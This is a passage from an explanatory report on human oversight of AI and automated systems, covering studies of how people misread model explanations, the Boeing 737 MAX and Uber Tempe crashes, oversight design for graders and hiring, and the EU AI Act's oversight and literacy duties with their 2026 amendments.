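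The researchers planted faults in American census data from 1994, then used the data to train models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. For one fault, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Real data can contain the same fault when someone fills in missing ages with the average. The models learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

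Only four of the 11 data scientists who explored the data questioned the spike. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt as noticing one. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

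In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts that the researchers had relabelled to make the least important inputs look the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others but considered it about as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant.

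People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, so the choice of tool matters. More experienced people also read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one person with four years of experience still saw no "red flags" in the relabelled charts.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), some SHAP users found information about misclassified cases confusing, but participants' scores rose after they had seen such cases and counterfactuals. Practice may explain part of the gain, but it still makes sense for designers to study the cases a model got wrong as well as a ranking of its inputs.

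*InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes checking SHAP's explanations by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM is about as accurate as the complex model, designers can generally trust the explanations. If it is much less accurate, the complex model is probably using combinations of inputs, which SHAP can't express with a single figure per input. For example, a large repair bill might be suspicious only when the car is old. The accuracy gap is usually very large for images and text, so designers should be wary of SHAP's explanations for a model that reads customers' letters.

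### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Designers also need to know what an operator's job is like when something goes wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control program called MCAS, which was not AI. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Faulty sensor readings made it do this repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

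The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019. The report describes how Boeing, when assessing the risk, assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement as a known type of fault and follow a memorised procedure, which included switching off the motor that moved the tail surface.

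Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, instead of the single problem the pilots in the simulator faced.

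The Lion Air crew countered the automatic movements more than 20 times in six minutes. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually switched off the motor and completed the flight, but even they responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed pilots would. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched off the motor, but they still had to pull on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that they switched it back on about half a minute before the crash.

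Boeing had also made the fault harder to diagnose. It left specific training on MCAS out of its pilot training plans, according to *Flying*, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing planned to downplay the system and rejected an indicator light for it. Pilots can't form a mental model of a system they have never heard of. However, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react were consistent with official guidance, so the regulator made the same mistake.

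Aerospace America reports that the NTSB recommended that manufacturers test how pilots react to all the alerts a failure could set off. An insurer could apply the same idea to a new warning on its fraud screen. Its designers would first watch claims handlers at work, then test the warning with a normal queue, ringing phones and the usual other alerts. They would count false alarms as well as errors caught. Asking handlers whether they like the screen would not be enough, since the redesigned Magentic-UI screen made people more confident about the errors they missed.

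### From two operators to one

Managers can remove a safeguard while trying to make the work more efficient. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, ignoring her earlier positions each time, and it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. They had also added a one-second delay before hard braking, partly to give the operator time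 to act. The design relied on the operator being attentive at the moments when the software was weakest.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down for nearly a third of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and probably would have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It found that she knew how the system worked, so more training on the technology would probably not have helped.

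Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and label unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made labelling easier and the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second chance to notice danger. A second person might also have been looking at the laptop when the woman crossed, but the operator would probably not have streamed television at the wheel with a colleague in the car.

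Uber also had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones this way. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash.

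Complacency was predictable on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times, and disciplining individuals did not deal with it. The NTSB found that the company had neither adequately recognised this risk nor developed effective measures against it.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and required a break after two hours in the driver's seat. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. These changes are sensible for a driving job, but a camera would be much less useful to an insurer, because a claims handler can look at a score without thinking about it.

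### Work that people can keep doing

A dull job can wear down attention in an office too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they needed and designed a better screen on paper.

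Most of them started by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. On reflection, they identified narrower tasks:

- finding points the AI had awarded wrongly, especially in unusual answers and those with zero or full marks;
- checking students whom the AI had narrowly failed;
- checking the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to grade.

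These tasks would find different errors. Someone who checks only narrow fails will miss students who passed unfairly, and the most enjoyable answers may not contain the most important mistakes. Managers therefore need to say which errors matter most and have someone check a random sample of the remaining answers.

Faas and colleagues compared the participants' ideas with research on *work design*, or how an employer arranges people's tasks, responsibilities and relationships. They used the SMART model, whose name stands for the five qualities in the table.

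| Quality of the work | What it means for an overseer | Features from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Using varied skills on problems that need thought | Separate areas for unusual and borderline answers |
| Mastery | Understanding the role, the AI and one's own results | The AI's average confidence for each exercise, and the effect of corrections on grades |
| Autonomous | Having some choice over how and when to check | Sorting, filtering and saving answers for later |
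| Relational | Having contact with colleagues and the people affected | Sharing odd answers with other graders, and adding comments for students |
| Tolerable | Having a manageable load and a clear role | Small goals with progress bars, and reminders to take breaks |

Some of these features have drawbacks. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it would make people go back to grading every answer. The software would then need another way to record which answers someone had checked. Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, with a human-like name or a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues warn that this could lead to bias and over-reliance.

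The workshops show what 12 people wanted after a short trial. Nobody tested whether the designs help people catch errors, or whether a progress bar still motivates people after six months. An employer could also reduce monotony by combining oversight with other work, without changing the screen.

### One hiring system, three overseers

Managers also have to decide who oversees what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with three layers of oversight. *Real-time* overseers check individual outputs, *systemic* overseers look for patterns across many outputs, and *compliance* overseers enforce laws and contracts. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene if necessary.

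One example is a company that asks job applicants to record video answers to interview questions. An AI system transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores.

| | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Each applicant's sound quality and transcription errors | The system's performance and its scores for different groups | Problems the others report |
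| Needs to be able to | Assess an applicant without the score | Interpret technical and fairness measures | Judge whether a problem is a fairness issue |
| Can intervene by | Ignoring the score | Warning the others or stopping the system | Warning the others, stopping the system or proposing a remedy |

Suppose an applicant gives a good answer but scores 41, and the hiring manager sees that the transcript is garbled. The manager ignores the score, assesses the video and reports the problem. The technician then finds that applicants with noisy recordings score 12 points lower on average than similar applicants with clear ones, which the manager could not have learned from one video. The compliance officer asks who tends to have noisy recordings, and stops the system if the lower scores unfairly disadvantage one group.

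This works only if the hiring manager has time. If 40 of 200 applicants have poor recordings and each takes 15 minutes to assess, the manager needs ten extra hours. The hiring manager in the example must also fill jobs quickly, which is a reason to accept the scores.

The example also leaves each overseer to decide how many transcription errors are too many. To measure those errors, someone needs a correct transcript of at least a sample of the videos. The company should settle details like these before it uses the system.

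When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for this case, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two overseers was responsible for what. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They did not test whether it prevents harm, but it seems useful for finding work that nobody has been assigned.

### Learning from overrides

Suppose claims handlers overrule 120 of 4,000 fraud scores in a month. Flood damage claims account for 200 of the scores and 48 of those overruled. The handlers have overruled 24% of the flood scores and about 2% of the others.

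The manager now has a good reason to investigate, but doesn't know whether the model or the handlers are wrong. To find out, the manager needs to order an investigation of a random sample of flood claims, including some where the handlers accepted the score. Looking only at overrides would repeat Uber's mistake of reviewing footage mainly after a complaint.

If the model is wrong, the designer can correct it, add a warning or remove the score from flood claims. If the handlers are wrong, they need to see the cases that show why. Either way, the manager should tell the handlers what the investigation found, since people who never hear back have little reason to keep recording why they disagreed.

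## What do laws and employers ask of the people who supervise AI?

Laws can limit an employer's choice of who checks an AI system and how those people are prepared. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Most of its rules on human oversight apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, and AI that serves a safety function in certain products.

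The fraud score in the claims office is probably not high-risk. The list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not car claims, and its entry on credit scoring leaves out fraud detection. The company that scores applicants' video interviews does fall under the high-risk rules, so it is a better example.

### Five abilities

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things these systems must enable their overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

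Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. At the hiring company, they need to know that background noise causes transcription errors and notice when scores look odd. The Act refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so a company can divide the work between a manager and a technician, as long as they tell each other what they find.

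They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because people can know about the bias and still follow bad advice. Even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when ChatGPT's advice was bad. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning on the screen, but hiding the score until the manager has written down an opinion might do more. The provider doesn't control some of the main causes of the bias, such as a deadline that leaves three minutes for each applicant.

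Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output correctly, which is easier than knowing what caused it. A hiring model's score of 41 out of 100 could mean that the applicant did better than 41% of the others, or that the applicant has an estimated 41% chance of being a successful hire. A manager could work out how the applicant ranks only if the first meaning is correct, in which case about 80 of 200 applicants did worse. The manager can learn in a few minutes which meaning is correct, without knowing why this applicant scored 41.

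The fourth ability is to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all. To do this well, the manager has to be able to assess an applicant without the score and feel free to disagree with it. A right to override is little help to a manager who feels, like the recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues, that disagreement needs defending.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. If the hiring system has already emailed rejections to half the applicants when the technician stops it, someone has to find out who received one and decide whether to reconsider them. A stop button may also be too slow for an AI agent.

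The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks are more useful than a joint one because a second person who has seen the first person's answer may just agree with it. But the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, and a false match there could lead to an arrest.

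### What overseers should receive

According to the Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations*, providers build the tools for oversight, and deployers choose people with the competence, training and authority to use them.

Providers must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must include the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups. With good instructions, the hiring company would therefore know how much noise increases transcription errors and whether the errors are more common among applicants whose first language isn't English. This is roughly the kind of error boundary that players in Bansal and colleagues' study had to learn by losing money, because they weren't told it in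 advance.

The instructions must also cover maintenance, including software updates, and any changes in performance that the provider had planned when it first assessed the system. But a provider can't describe a weakness it doesn't know about. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to examine a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. They argue that the provider of such a system may struggle to get technical information from the model's developer, which makes oversight harder for the deployer. They propose a checklist of questions for providers and leave measuring its benefits to future research.

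Deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The law lists competence and training separately, so a course certificate alone shouldn't prove competence. It doesn't define support, but time is an obvious form of it. An employer who gives the hiring manager no extra time to assess applicants with poor recordings provides little support for oversight.

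Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. One garbled transcript wouldn't normally justify these steps, but forty with the same pattern might. Someone therefore has to collect reports from different managers and recognise when the reports together indicate a fault in the system.

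### Later dates and a softer duty

Most employers don't have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

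Many systems may remain exempt for longer, because those already on the market or in use before the relevant date must comply only once their design changes significantly. A manager whose company installs a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore supervise it for years without the protection of Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

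The amendment also changed Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers every provider and deployer, including the claims office. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help develop that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

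The amending law's two main reasons are that strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and that they placed an extra burden on smaller companies. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an "obligation of means", which requires an organisation to make an effort but not to achieve a set result.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because the words "to their best extent" had already softened the old duty. But an authority could previously have asked whether claims handlers knew enough, and it will now find it easier to ask what the insurer did to teach them. The insurer must still consider its staff's knowledge and experience and the people the system affects, so a lesson on the claims the model gets wrong would fit the requirement better than a general video about AI. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written before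 the amendment, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the AI literacy duty began on 2 August 2026. Researchers have rarely compared people with and without AI literacy lessons, so it's hard to say how much protection the duty's softer wording removes. The softer wording doesn't weaken Article 26, which will still require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

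Employers have about a year to work out what competence means for listed high-risk uses, and official help is incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* devoted to Article 14. A European standard on transparency and human oversight is also being drafted. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), the Serbian entry for the draft, describes it as intended mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, so it may not help a manager who has to choose and train overseers.

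### Couriers, Californians and driverless cars

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as other countries with rules about human involvement, but describes their requirements as less specific than the EU's. Three other sets of rules define the supervisor's job in different ways.

| Rules | Who the supervisor is | What the supervisor must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
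|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Staff who oversee a platform's automated decisions about workers | Evaluate these decisions and override them | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
| California's privacy regulations | A person who reviews a significant decision, such as whom to hire | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, and change the decision | In force, with duties for automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
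| German road traffic law | The "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle | Judge a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, switch off the driving function, and contact passengers | In force since 2021 |

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. The EU has about 43 million such workers (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Software can assign their tasks, set their pay and cut them off from the app. Under the directive, only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers also gain the right to have a person review significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

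The directive requires platforms to employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. It also protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection, though someone who fears for their job may hesitate to overrule a system their employer paid for.

A directive binds companies in a country only once it is written into that country's law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before the deadline. Most couriers in the EU therefore don't yet have these protections in national law.

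California's rules on automated decisions apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company that uses software this way must notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties don't apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

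In the EU, by contrast, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). California's approach gives companies a reason to train their reviewers, but also a reason to exaggerate how much those reviewers do. A recruiter who gets through 600 scored applications in an eight-hour day has only 48 seconds to analyse each application and its score, and the regulations set no minimum review time.

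German law gives the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle a narrower task. If, for example, a parked van blocks the lane and the vehicle can pass only by crossing a solid line, the vehicle must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must refuse to carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

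This arrangement avoids two of the problems Bainbridge described, because the supervisor doesn't have to watch an uneventful screen for hours or take over within seconds. But it works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help. Uber's test car in Tempe never correctly predicted the woman's path, so a supervisor who relied on the car for an alert would not have helped.

### Can people do what the law asks?

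Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that most people can't provide the oversight the policies require. They accept bad advice from algorithms, reject good advice and seldom recognise which is which.

Green then argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The public feels safer, so the agency can keep using an algorithm it might otherwise have had to abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

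The Tempe crash shows how legal blame can fall on one person. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, but the NTSB had also found fault with Uber's safeguards.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight", which the forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* calls a promising approach. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead. This process suits a police force better than a private insurer, because an insurer's customers have no vote on the software it uses.

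Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They proposed the four conditions that Ditz and colleagues list, and argue that oversight can be effective when an overseer meets them. Whether an overseer meets them depends on the system's design and the working environment as well as the person, so poor results in one setting don't show that oversight must fail everywhere. The table compares the four conditions with the AI Act.

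| Condition | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Instructions for use, and a system whose limits and output people can understand | Weaknesses the provider hasn't discovered |
| Causal power | Authority, and the ability to override or stop the system | Actions that nobody can reverse |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, and "necessary support" | How much time and rest overseers get |
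| Fitting intentions | No specific provision | Targets that reward quick approval |

The Act also sets separate requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as accuracy and data quality, and Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at the risks that remain once these are met. The Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so it doesn't make individual overseers answer to the authorities, though an employer can still discipline a manager who missed an error.

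Research in workplaces gives each side some support. The child-welfare screeners, who had evidence besides the score, often investigated even when the score was mistakenly low, which we would not expect from Green's argument. But they were worse at noticing mistakenly high scores. Green is therefore too pessimistic about people who have independent evidence and time to use it, but probably right about a reviewer who sees only the score and has 48 seconds to review it.

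Sterz and colleagues' conditions could help an organisation design oversight, and the evidence Green demands would show whether the design worked. The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate their systems are, but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. A hiring company could still try a simple test by adding ten recordings with known transcription errors to a batch of 200, then counting how many of the ten the manager reports and how many false alarms the manager raises.

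### What employers look for and whom they train

Job advertisements give some idea of what employers want from people who work with AI. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, analysed online adverts. It concluded that most workers whose jobs AI affects will not need specialised skills such as machine learning. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employers most often asked for management and business skills, including project management, finance and administration.

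The share of job adverts in these occupations that asked for at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points over the period studied. But when the OECD compared individual workplaces, it found signs that demand for these skills was beginning to fall in those more exposed to AI. AI may have started to do some of the work that required them. Most of the adverts predate the spread of current chatbots and agents, so employers may want something different now.

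Job adverts also describe a supervisor's work poorly. "Project management" could include checking an AI agent's work, or only booking meetings. Employers may list skills they never test at interview and leave out ones they take for granted, such as noticing that an invoice looks wrong. Counts of the phrase "AI skills" are similarly hard to interpret, because it can refer to building a model, writing prompts or checking the results.

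Training seems to lag behind the need for it. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, surveyed workers in 11 member states in 2024. About four in ten thought they needed to develop their AI skills, but only about 15% had taken any AI-related training. In *Bridging the AI skills gap* (2025), the OECD examined training courses in Australia, Germany, Singapore and the United States and found that between 0.3% and 5.5% included any AI content. These figures probably understate what people learn, since they leave out practice on the job and advice from colleagues. They may also overstate how much training prepares people to supervise AI, because a course on writing better prompts counts as AI training even if it doesn't cover checking the answers.

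Surveys like these ask workers whether they use AI, feel prepared or have had training. They seldom test whether workers can tell a wrong output from a right one. Self-assessment is a poor substitute, as the confident programmers who missed silent defects showed. Large-scale direct testing is possible. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills gave reading, mathematics and problem-solving tasks to about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. A future survey could add a few AI-written answers, some wrong, and record which ones people accept.
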